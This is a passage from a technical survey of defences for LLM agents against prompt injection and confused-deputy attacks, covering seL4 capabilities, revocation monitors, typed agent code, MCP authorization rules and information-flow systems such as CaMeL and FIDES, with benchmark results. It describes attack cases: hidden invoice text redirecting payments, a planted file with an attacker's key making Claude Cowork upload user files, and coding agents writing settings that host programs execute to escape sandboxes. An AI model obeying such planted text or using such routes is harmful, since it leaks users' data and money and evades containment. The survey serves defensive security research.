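Moving the agent to seL4 made little difference by itself, since attacks succeeded in 52% of cases when the benchmark ran without seL4. Limiting the functions the agent could call had a large effect. When planted text misled the model into calling functions outside its set, the kernel refused all 2,095 calls. Of the 358 attacks that succeeded with all functions available, the kernel directly stopped 233, and another 90 failed for other reasons, such as the model not following the planted text that time.

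Neither drop in completed tasks was statistically significant, but 37 tasks are too few to rule out a real one, and a company would notice if its agents finished 58% of their work instead of 68%. Some tasks fail because the model calls a function it doesn't need and the kernel blocks the call.

Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that made every call the attack required, to represent an attacker in full control of the agent's code. With all functions available, the script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. With the limited set, the kernel stopped 181 of the 248 (73%). The remaining 27% is a better guide to the danger from a misaligned component than the 7%, because it doesn't depend on how often an attack manages to mislead gpt-4o-mini.

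Every attack that got through used only functions that the task needed. About half of those against the model used `send_money`, which the agent had so it could pay a bill. The capability doesn't restrict who receives the money, so these attacks named the attacker as the recipient.

The experiment measures the value of least privilege more than that of a verified kernel, because any working filter outside the agent would have refused the same calls. A verified kernel should help when an attacker looks for a way around the filter, but AgentDojo doesn't test that, and the seL4 proofs don't cover this build on an emulated machine. Using the reference solutions to choose which functions to grant is also a best case. Someone who grants functions before knowing the task would probably grant more, and more attacks would succeed. Alhindi tested one small model on two of the four parts of the benchmark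 and didn't measure speed, because timings on an emulator would not reflect real hardware.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on all four parts, with 949 attack cases. They wrote one policy for each part beforehand instead of choosing functions for each task. The attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's task completion rate fell only from 75.7% to 75.0% under attack, but it fell by 7.2 percentage points without an attack. These results can't be attributed to capabilities alone, because AGENTCAP also uses a form of information-flow control. It checks whether a sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment, came from a trusted source. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

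### Grants that outlive their task

Alhindi's team is fixed before the machine starts, which suits an accounts office. But a coding agent may discover halfway through a job that it needs another file, perhaps for only a few minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what happens when such a temporary grant remains in force after the reason for it has gone.

In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one source file and carry it through to a second. At first it can use only the first file and its test. A contract written in advance allows the agent to request the second file, and when it does, a reference monitor called PORTICO issues temporary handles for reading and writing that file. Once the test passes, PORTICO withdraws the handles and rejects any attempt to use them again. A request for unrelated packaging notes fails because the contract lists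 them as forbidden.

The monitor uses only trusted events to determine that a task has ended, such as the result of a test it ran or a person's decision. It ignores the model's claims that it has finished or still needs the file, because a hijacked agent could otherwise keep its access by claiming to be busy.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the work in all ten test runs. When the agent then tried to read the file again, PORTICO refused in all ten runs. It also blocked all six scripted attempts to write through an old handle. The other system allowed every one of these reads and writes, as a system without revocation would be expected to. The results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't show how often a real agent would misuse an old grant.

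The cost in completed work is more informative:

| Permissions | Completed, of 185 controlled runs |
|---|---|
| Starting permissions only | 21% |
| PORTICO, with temporary grants | 161 (87%) |
| Fixed list for the whole run | 180 (97%) |

Starting permissions alone were safe but nearly useless, because most of the tasks needed extra permissions. Temporary grants recovered most of the loss. In another 42 runs on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 and a version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts withdrew access too early, and some agents didn't request it again.

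Revoking the capability to read a file also leaves any text the agent has already read in its conversation, so it only prevents further reading. For secrets, the important decision is whether to grant access at all. Revocation is more useful for the power to write, pay or send.

### Capabilities in the code that agents write

A kernel gives capabilities to a whole program. But many agents now write a short program for each step instead of requesting tools one at a time. One program might read confidential contracts and then send an email, and the kernel can't detect whether the email contains the contracts.

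Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* using the programming language Scala. In an experimental version of Scala's type system, the type of every value records which capabilities the value can use. A function that writes to file f has a type that mentions f. A function whose type mentions no capabilities is pure, so it can calculate but can't write a file, send a message or otherwise affect the outside world. The compiler rejects any code that uses a capability its type doesn't declare, before the program runs.

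The system, called TACIT, puts confidential data in a container named Classified. An agent's program can process the contents only with pure functions, and the result goes into another Classified container. Opening a container requires a separate capability.

This can keep suppliers' bank details from the model provider. A hosted model could write a program to compare invoices with orders without itself receiving any invoices. If a step needs a language model to read the text, the program can pass the text to a second model that has no tools and runs on the invoiced company's own machine.

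The types can also make a capability temporary. For example, a program can receive access to a folder for only one block of code. If the agent writes code that would keep the access after the block ends, perhaps by returning a function that still uses the folder, the compiler rejects it, so no monitor has to withdraw the access.

All this relies on a different TCB from seL4's. It includes the Scala compiler, the system that runs the compiled code, the library through which the code reaches files and networks, and any local model. Some Scala features let a program bypass type checking, so TACIT compiles agents' code in a "safe mode" that bans those features.

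*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) takes the idea further by letting a running program call a model to write its next piece of code. The compiler checks the new code as if a programmer had written it at that point, so the code can use only the variables, tools and capabilities available there. The compiler accepts or rejects each piece as a whole. In one example, a model writes two lines. The first subtracts 50 from a balance of 100, and the second contains a type error. The compiler rejects both lines, so the balance doesn't change.

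On AgentDojo, very few attacks succeeded against either system. The table gives totals for all four parts of the benchmark, and the range across the parts for completed tasks:

| Model | System | Successful attacks, of 949 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 0 | 40–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 7 | 43–64% |
| o4-mini | TACIT | 1 | 48–69% |
| o4-mini | LACUNA | 1 | 50–71% |

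About the same number of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which tracks where each value in a program came from. None succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one did with o4-mini. The comparison doesn't include an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many attacks would have succeeded without the defences or how many more tasks the agent would have completed.

A different benchmark gives some idea of how much LACUNA reduces task performance. On 392 simulated customer-service tasks, DeepSeek's V4 Flash model solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe the two as "on par", which understates the 14-point gap. A weaker Gemini model solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls.

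One difficulty is that models have to write correct Scala. On the retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the DeepSeek model's code. For the weaker Gemini model, the rate ranged from 3.2% on retail tasks to 89% on telecom tasks, where the model made little progress. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen much less Scala than Python in training. Rejected code never runs, so it does no harm, but the model has to try again, which takes time and money.

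Zhao and colleagues also warn that the protection depends on how tightly the developer restricts the available capabilities. If a task legitimately needs a capability, the compiler won't stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse it.

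## The confused deputy

Many of the attacks that got past capability systems in tests used a function the agent legitimately needed, such as sending money. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone induces it to use its authority for a person who lacks that authority. The problem predates language models and was one of the early arguments for capabilities.

### The compiler and the billing file

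The name comes from a "nearly true" story that Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept a file in SYSX, called STAT, that recorded which language features people used. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

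The same directory held BILL, the company's billing records. A customer learned the name and entered it as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers and rejects several checks the compiler might have made. It could not refuse files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse everything in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. Refusing only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and the staff would have had to change the compiler whenever they added one.

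In Hardy's view, the compiler was confused because its authority came from two sources, the customer who ran it and its licence. It was supposed to use the customer's authority to write the debugging output and the licence to write the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which to use. Its request contained only a file name, and the operating system granted it if either authority was enough.

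Tymshare's first repair was a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which authority to use. If the compiler had used the customer's authority, its request for BILL would have failed. But some programs needed more than two hats, and the repair didn't extend easily to authority over things other than files. The rules for opening a file were already complicated. When Hardy last wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

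### A condition for agents

Siu and colleagues define the problem for agents using a set R of permissions. The pair (a, b) belongs to R if a may access b. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent's action reaches a target for which:

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

In one example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee is not allowed to read the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work. The agent answers using its own permission when it should have used the employee's.

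The condition fits BILL, but it also fits STAT. Customers weren't supposed to write to the statistics file either, yet the compiler wrote to it for them on every run, as intended. People use deputies to get things done that they can't do directly. A supplier has no access to the invoice company's bank, but a valid invoice should still lead to a payment. The condition therefore shows where confusion is possible, but deciding whether it has occurred requires knowing whose authority the action should have used.

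Siu and colleagues define several related failures separately. The table applies their definitions to the invoice pipeline and adds an ordinary software flaw for comparison:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | The agent uses its own permission for a user who lacks it | A junior clerk asks the checker for every supplier's bank details and gets them |
| Indirect prompt injection | An unauthenticated source causes an action that doesn't serve the task | Hidden text in an invoice makes the reader forward the mailbox |
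| Capability misuse | The agent uses a permission it has for something the task doesn't need | The checker searches staff records while matching an order |
| Malicious tool | A tool does something other than what it declares | The bank tool pays a different account and reports success |
| Software flaw | Code doesn't do what its programmer intended | A malformed PDF takes control of the reader |

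The clerk in the first row is a genuine user who deceives nobody, so training the model to ignore planted instructions wouldn't help. The company could prevent the leak by having the checker run the query with the clerk's permissions.

Hardy points out that the compiler's debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence, although nobody had changed that code. A reviewer who read only the compiler would not have found the flaw.

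Under these definitions, a hijacked invoice reader is prompt injection and not a confused deputy, because the supplier isn't an authenticated user. Other researchers use "confused deputy" for both, and Hardy's description fits this case because the supplier lacks access, the agent has it, and the supplier's words get the agent to use it. The rest of this section uses the wider sense.

### Do capabilities help a language model?

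Capabilities solve the problem at Tymshare. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, much as the shell passes open files to cat. A customer who isn't allowed to write to BILL has no capability for that file, and so can't pass one to the compiler. Hardy reports that systems built this way were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms.

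It is tempting to conclude that giving an agent capabilities would solve its problem too. The argument would go like this:

1. A deputy goes wrong when a request names a resource without carrying the right to use it.
2. In a capability system, whoever makes a request has to supply a capability for the resource.
3. The deputy uses the requester's capabilities for the requester's purposes and its own for its own.
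4. Therefore nobody can use the deputy to reach anything they couldn't reach themselves.

Requests that carry no access rights explain what happened at Tymshare, and they are common with agents. If an email asks for a file and the model has a tool that opens any company file by name, the email's request plays the same role as the file name in Hardy's story. But a request to a model doesn't have to name anything. An email might say only that a supplier's bank details have changed, and the model may work out which tool to use in response.

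The claim about who supplies the capability holds at the kernel but not inside the agent. On a kernel like seL4, an agent without a capability for the bank can't call the bank, whatever its model reads. But suppliers send only text, and the agent already holds every capability it will use. Its scaffold gives the model a list of tool names, and any text in the prompt can mention them, so the agent's authority over those tools is ambient again.

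The third step matters most. The compiler would satisfy it because a programmer decided in advance that debugging output goes to the customer's file and statistics go to STAT, and no input could change that code. A model chooses again each time it acts, from a single run of text that mixes the user's instructions with suppliers' emails and the output of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that, unlike in the operating-system case, the choice is probabilistic and depends on the prompt, and the hostile request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit call. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that programmers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a language model.

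Asking the model to state which purpose it is acting for doesn't help much. AGENTCAP, the token system described earlier, requires each request to declare an intent, such as paying a bill, so that a token issued for one declared purpose can't be used for another. But the model supplies the declaration, so a hijacked model can declare "pay a bill" while paying the attacker. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao accept this and don't treat the declared intent as evidence of good behaviour. They conclude that limiting capabilities isn't enough when an attacker can influence the arguments, so AGENTCAP also checks where the recipient's name came from.

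A weaker conclusion still holds, that text can't take an agent beyond the capabilities it already has. This limit is very useful if the agent has few capabilities, and most useful if they all come from the party whose text it reads. David C passes on a rule that achieves this by dropping a model's privileges to the sender's. To follow it strictly, the invoice company could start a new reader for each email, with access to nothing else in the mailbox, so that one supplier's text could never expose another supplier's prices.

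Some tasks can't be divided like this. A coding agent that fixes a bug reported by a stranger has to read the stranger's report and change the company's private code. Its model reads text from one party while holding the authority of another, and no arrangement of capabilities can determine which of the stranger's sentences it should act on.

### An approved domain and a stranger's key

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after Anthropic released a research preview of Cowork. According to Anthropic, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The network proxy checked the destination and allowed the traffic, because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. The design relied on every request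 to those servers being made for the user.

PromptArmor blamed known but unresolved isolation flaws, while Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly". They disagree partly about what counts as the sandbox. The virtual machine confined the program inside it, but its network filter allowed something nobody meant to allow.

Anthropic had thought of its egress allowlist as a list of safe destinations, and now suggests thinking of each entry as a capability grant. An entry gives the agent every function available through that domain, which here included uploading files to any Anthropic account. Similarly, if the invoice company allowed a file-sharing site because some suppliers send invoices through it, the reader could also upload documents there, possibly to a stranger's account.

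The attacker's request carried a right, as Hardy's remedy requires, in the form of the key to the attacker's account. But anyone can put such a key in a document, which is the weakness behind Boebert's objection. Cowork needed a way to refuse a capability that came from outside.

The repair adds another proxy, which intercepts requests to Anthropic's servers and passes only those that carry the virtual machine's own session token. It rejects any other key and blocks headers that would make the server fetch material itself. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because the servers can't tell Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. However, hostile code that took over the guest's kernel could presumably interfere with a proxy running there. The repair also covers only Anthropic's own domain, so other approved sites with accounts open to the public need similar treatment.

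*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) proves a general version of this limit. It considers a monitor that decides whether to allow a message based on its sender, purpose, kind of data, operation and destination, but not its content or the amount of data. If the monitor allows a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can read, it must also allow a secret message with the same attributes, because the two messages are identical in everything the monitor checks.

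Their experiments show the limit in practice. The researchers tested DelegateGuard, their capability monitor, against 26 attacks designed to probe its limits, most of which stayed within the granted authority. Three attacks succeeded, all in a code-review task whose legitimate output was a public comment. A filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret stopped all 26 but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks. In a further set of attacks, treating every legitimate destination as internal eliminated all the leaks. Cowork's session token has a similar effect, since uploads can now reach only an account belonging to the user.

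The experiments also show that a single careless grant can let many attacks through. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks in another set when each agent had only the permissions its task needed. This is unsurprising, because each attack required something outside the grant. When the researchers added one outside web address to the grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor still worked correctly.

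### Files that programs on the host trust

A deputy can also be a program outside the sandbox. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings by the security company Pillar in four coding agents: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program on the host later read the file and acted on it, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox.

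Coding agents need to write in the developer's project folder, which holds settings for editors and other development tools as well as source code. Some of these settings tell the tools what to run, and the tools run with the developer's full permissions. They rely on the assumption that the developer, or someone the developer trusts, wrote the settings. That assumption no longer holds once a sandboxed agent can write in the same folder.

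This is much closer to Hardy's story than a hijacked model is. The editor is ordinary software, its authority comes from the developer, and the file doesn't show who is asking for that authority. The classic remedy should therefore work. If the tool that reads the project's settings ran with access only to the project, a hostile setting could do no more than the agent already can. Cohen and colleagues recommend running such helpers under the agent's restrictions where possible and recording which files the agent wrote.

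Two of the four categories of failure involve a confused deputy that acts with more authority than the agent has. In one, host programs treat settings as code. In the other, the agent could contact privileged background services. The remaining categories are sandboxes that block an incomplete list of dangerous operations, which is a gap in the boundary itself, and lists that approve "safe" commands by name regardless of their arguments.

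The vendors fixed five of the seven findings. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google didn't patch the two in Antigravity, which it rated as hard to exploit because the developer would first have to trust a hostile project. Pillar replied that this is an everyday risk for such tools. That seems right, since developers regularly use coding agents on other people's projects.

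Every useful agent writes something that another program will read, and a sandbox can still restrict it. The invoice reader writes records for the checker, but its sandbox prevents it from reaching the bank. Cohen and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that an agent which can write the future inputs of other systems was "never sandboxed in the first place". But whether a sandbox protects the host also depends on every host program that reads the agent's files, so those programs belong in the TCB.

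### Three frameworks and a check on values

Developers often build scaffolds from existing frameworks. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public source code of specific versions of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. He looked for a default check that runs after the model produces a tool call and refuses the call if its particular values aren't allowed.

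LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all lacked such a check. All three limit which tools the model can use, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating, although a tool's name on a list isn't a capability in the sense of an unforgeable reference. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the model's arguments. They check only the form of the arguments, so they can reject an account number of the wrong type but not a well-formed one that belongs to a thief. Stripe's toolkit also limits the permissions of the account key, but within these limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

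Developers can add their own checks, such as human approval, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't describe the defaults as vulnerabilities. The danger arises when a developer connects a tool that moves money and assumes the framework handles authorization. He read only public code, so Stripe's remote servers may perform checks he couldn't examine.

His remedy, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools and tests each call in order:

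1. Is the tool in the policy?
2. Is every restricted argument, such as a payout account, in its approved set?
3. If the call moves money, is the amount an ordinary number between zero and the ceiling?
4. If the call needs an idempotency key, is there one? This is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request.

ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes every test, and an error during a test counts as a refusal. No part of the policy may come from a model, even indirectly. Otherwise an attacker could get the model to add an account to the approved set and then pay it.

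In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, the same tool call tried to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default path carried it out, and ScopeGate refused it. The other tests gave these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get past the check | All refused |
| 40 rounds against a model that could read the reasons for each refusal | All 29 unauthorized calls refused |
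| 10 unauthorized payouts attempted by Latam-GPT | All refused |
| 10 legitimate calls | All allowed |

The prepared attempts found a fault in an earlier version, which checked only whether an amount was above the ceiling. A special value meaning "not a number" passed because it is never above anything. The third question is worded as it is because the earlier check wrongly assumed that every amount is a number.

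These results don't rule out a successful attack on ScopeGate. Mellafe Zuvic built the gate and designed its tests, and he states that the zeros apply only to these attempts and this attacker. The evidence that the gate rarely blocks legitimate calls is weaker still, because ten such calls without a refusal are compatible with a true refusal rate of about one in four. The approved set in the demonstration contained a single account, but the invoice company adds suppliers every week. Every new supplier's payment would fail until an employee approved the account, and a fraudster might try to deceive that employee.

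A check on values narrows the deputy's choices. Instead of being able to pay anyone, the payer can pay only listed accounts, up to a set amount. This comes close to giving the payer a separate capability for each supplier, but the model could still pay the wrong supplier from the list.

The choice of model also matters, though it is no substitute. In a separate test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented the unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. Flagship models attempted it in 19% of trials on average. Cheaper models, which he expects companies to use for large volumes of work, attempted it in 60%.

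### Rules in the Model Context Protocol

The confused deputy problem can also arise in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), where some servers act as a proxy between agent programs and an outside service, such as an online drive. MCP's *Security Best Practices* describes a case in which the drive identifies the proxy by one fixed ID, whichever program is using it. Once a user has approved that ID, the drive may store the approval and not ask again. A stranger's program that registers with the proxy could then access the user's files without the user's consent, because the drive treats approval of the proxy as approval of every program behind it.

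The guidance therefore requires the proxy to keep its own list of the programs each user has approved and to check it before contacting the drive. Its consent page must show the program's name, the permissions requested and the address that will receive access. The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecates the automatic registration this attack depends on, but Model Context Protocol warns that proxies that still support it remain exposed.

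The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds two rules about access tokens. A server must reject any token that wasn't issued specifically for it, and it must never forward a client's token to another service. To call that service, it must obtain a separate token. A service that receives a forwarded token might treat the request as the server's own, or assume that the server had already checked the token. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes these requirements as lessons from earlier confused deputy failures.

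Another MCP rule departs from pure capability systems, in which holding a reference is enough to use it. A server that needs to remember something between requests, such as the contents of a shopping cart, gives the agent an identifier that the agent sends back as an ordinary argument. MCP forbids servers from treating possession of this identifier as proof of identity, and recommends tying each identifier to a verified user. This is sensible because other people may read the text that contains the identifier, and an attacker may be able to guess the identifier. seL4 can rely on possession because its capabilities never appear in text.

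These rules establish which program is making a request and which user approved it, but not whose words led the model to make it. Suppose the invoice company's accountant approves an agent that pays bills through an MCP server, and hidden text in an invoice causes the model to request a payment to a fraudster. The token was issued for the right server and the right user approved the right program, so the server will make the payment unless it also checks the recipient.

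## Tracking which data may influence an action

The payer in the invoice pipeline must be able to send money. Capabilities can stop it from doing anything else, and a check on values can limit it to listed accounts, but neither detects what led the payer to choose a particular account. It may have been an email saying that a supplier has changed banks. To stop such payments, a system has to track which data influenced each action.

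According to Siu and colleagues, a perfect check would need one function to identify which input contained the instruction the agent followed and another to trace that input to its source. They call these functions oracles because a perfect version may not exist. Information-flow control avoids this difficulty by treating everything a model has read as a possible influence on everything the model writes afterwards.

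### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the labels before an action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the idea to agents. In its simplest form, a label has two parts. One is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other is public (P) or secret (S). When a program or model derives z from x and y, the result takes the more restrictive value of each part:

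ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

Suppose the checker compares a purchase order, which is trusted and secret, with a price list from the supplier's website, which is untrusted and public. The result is labeled (T, S) ⊔ (U, P) = (U, S) because the supplier could have affected it and outsiders shouldn't read it.

A secrecy label can also be more detailed and list the people allowed to read a piece of data. Combining two such labels keeps only the people on both lists. If the accountant and the buyer may read an order, and the accountant and the lawyer may read a contract, only the accountant may read a summary of both.

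Two rules cover most tool calls. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision and the important arguments are trusted. It may send a message only if every recipient is allowed to read the contents. Costa and colleagues point out that the second rule doesn't prevent prompt injection by itself, but it limits the damage. Planted text could still cause the agent to send a message, but not one containing secrets the recipient isn't allowed to read.

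Every invoice comes from outside, so under the rule about payments the invoice company could never act on one. It needs deliberate exceptions. Endorsement accepts untrusted data as trusted, for example after an accountant phones the supplier to confirm a new account number. Declassification releases secret data, for example when the company publishes its total spending for the year. Both replace the rule with someone's judgement, so a reviewer should be able to find every place where they are used.

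### Two models and a controller

A model that has read a hostile email can't be trusted to make a payment afterwards. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Simon Willison proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools but never reads the email, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

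If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1, then to have $VAR1 summarized. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display $VAR2. Throughout, the privileged model handles only the variables' names, not their contents. Willison allows the controller to pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model in only one case, when the answer must come from a fixed list of categories and the controller has checked that it is on the list.

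Willison published his design without a benchmark and described it as "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. It also doesn't protect against a user pasting hostile text into the request, as an employee did in Anthropic's credential exercise.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind later found that the pattern protects the choice of steps but not the data used in them. If the privileged model uses the quarantined model to extract the account number from an invoice, malicious text in the invoice may cause the quarantined model to return a fraudster's account number. The privileged model will then pay that account, even though it never read the malicious text.

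### One invoice through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds labels to the two-model pattern. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works with a short example, which is easy to adapt to the invoice company. Suppose the accountant types, "Pay the invoice that Hartwell Paper emailed today." The privileged model turns this into a plan in a restricted form of Python:

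```
email = latest_email(supplier="Hartwell Paper")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", email)
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The payment then goes as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the whole plan from the accountant's request. It hasn't read the email, so nothing in the email can add a step.
2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the first line. It tags the email with its source and with the people who may read it.
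3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return an amount and an account. Hidden text in the email persuades the model to return a fraudster's account. The interpreter tags both values as derived from the email.
4. Before it calls the bank, the interpreter runs the company's policy for payments, a Python function that receives the arguments and their tags. The policy requires a trusted account. This one came from an email, so the interpreter refuses the payment or asks the accountant to approve it.

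A better plan would look up Hartwell's account in the company's own supplier list, so the fraudster's text would not affect where the money went. The plan would take only the amount from the email, and the policy could accept that untrusted amount if it matched the purchase order.

CaMeL calls the tags capabilities. Unlike a capability in seL4, which gives its holder the right to use an object, a tag only describes data.

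The design has the same privacy benefit as TACIT, since the company that hosts the privileged model never receives the email. The quarantined model has an easier job, so it can be small enough to run on the invoice company's own computer.

Since the plan exists before anything runs, a program can also check it in advance. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, translate the plan into a finite set of states and use a model checker, a program that searches every path through them. This allows rules about the whole run, such as a rule that no payment may happen before the invoice has matched an order:

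AG(pay ⇒ matched)

AG means "in every state on every path". If a payment can occur without a match on some path, the model checker returns that path, and the planning model can use it to repair the plan. CaMeL by itself would detect the problem only at the payment, after using time and tokens on the earlier steps. The advance check assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it can reject some safe plans.

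### A replication in 2026

According to its developers, CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the benchmark that Alhindi used to test agents on seL4. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL again on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks with two newer models. They ran each task three times, with the policies on and off:

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
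|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |

The number of attacks varies because some runs didn't finish. With the policies off, separating the two models defeated nearly every attack. Turning the policies on stopped the last few but roughly halved the number of completed tasks. These results don't show that the policies are unnecessary, because in about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so it fails whatever the labels are. An attacker who knew that the company used CaMeL would target the values instead, as the fraudster did with Hartwell's account.

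Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's label tracking. They are developing an alternative, but the gaps are specific enough for anyone to check. CaMeL labels a variable when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when the secret causes the program to leave it unchanged. The variable then stays public, even though its value reveals the secret. The tracking relied on the assumption that a monitor needs to follow only the steps a run takes, an error researchers had described in the 1970s. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop outside the part that tracks labels, so the information each refusal reveals can build up over many attempts. And when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer string, CaMeL treated the result as trusted.

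Python may make such gaps more likely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that the language's flexible types, use of exceptions to control a program and ability to inspect itself prevent strong guarantees about information flow. It recommends rebuilding the interpreter around a small language designed for security.

### FIDES

CaMeL's planning model writes its plan before reading any results. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the previous result. FIDES also keeps a label for the whole conversation.

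When a tool returns data, FIDES shows the planning model only the parts that wouldn't make the conversation's label more restrictive and stores the rest in variables. For an email, the model might see a verified sender and a date, but only a variable name in place of the body. The model can pass the variable to a tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening it makes the conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions.

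FIDES can also label an answer by how much information it can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. A policy can therefore use a limited kind of endorsement, accepting the answer to "Does this email contain an invoice?" while still refusing free text from the same email.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all four parts of AgentDojo. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, using GPT-4o:

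| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

After correcting the benchmark's misjudged cases, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent without checks and none on any design with checks. Adding labels and checks to the ordinary agent was therefore enough to stop the attacks. The variables in FIDES recovered some of the lost work, but without policy checks 21 attacks still succeeded, because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and carrying on.

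The result of zero calls for some caution because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every type of data field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses, but a company has to label its data without knowing where the attacks will be.

GPT-4o is also an old model by now. With o1, a slightly newer model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same checks, compared with 8 points more with GPT-4o. With the checks off, FIDES with o1 completed only 6.3 points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent, so much of GPT-4o's difficulty seems to have been with handling variables. The extra questions to the quarantined model also take time and tokens, and Costa and colleagues had not tried to reduce either.

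Their proof concerns explicit secrecy, which is weaker than the noninterference that seL4 provides between partitions. Explicit secrecy covers secret data copied into an action, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly call any tool with a publicly visible effect.

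### A proof about the agent's own interpreter

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for agents that write and run their own code. They designed a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, in which every value carries a label, as does the conversation with the model. A program can implement the two-model pattern in a few lines by copying the conversation, clearing the copy, asking about the email there, and returning the answer marked as untrusted. If a secret decides which branch a program takes, the interpreter stops the run when the program tries to add to a public conversation inside that branch, which closes the gap that CaMeL left.

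The main theorem compares two runs that differ only in data that should make no difference, such as the text of an untrusted email. A model's replies are random, so the theorem is about probabilities. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities of a trusted result q in the two cases. They may add up to less than one, because the interpreter may block a run or the program may never finish. The theorem states that some third set of numbers ω satisfies:

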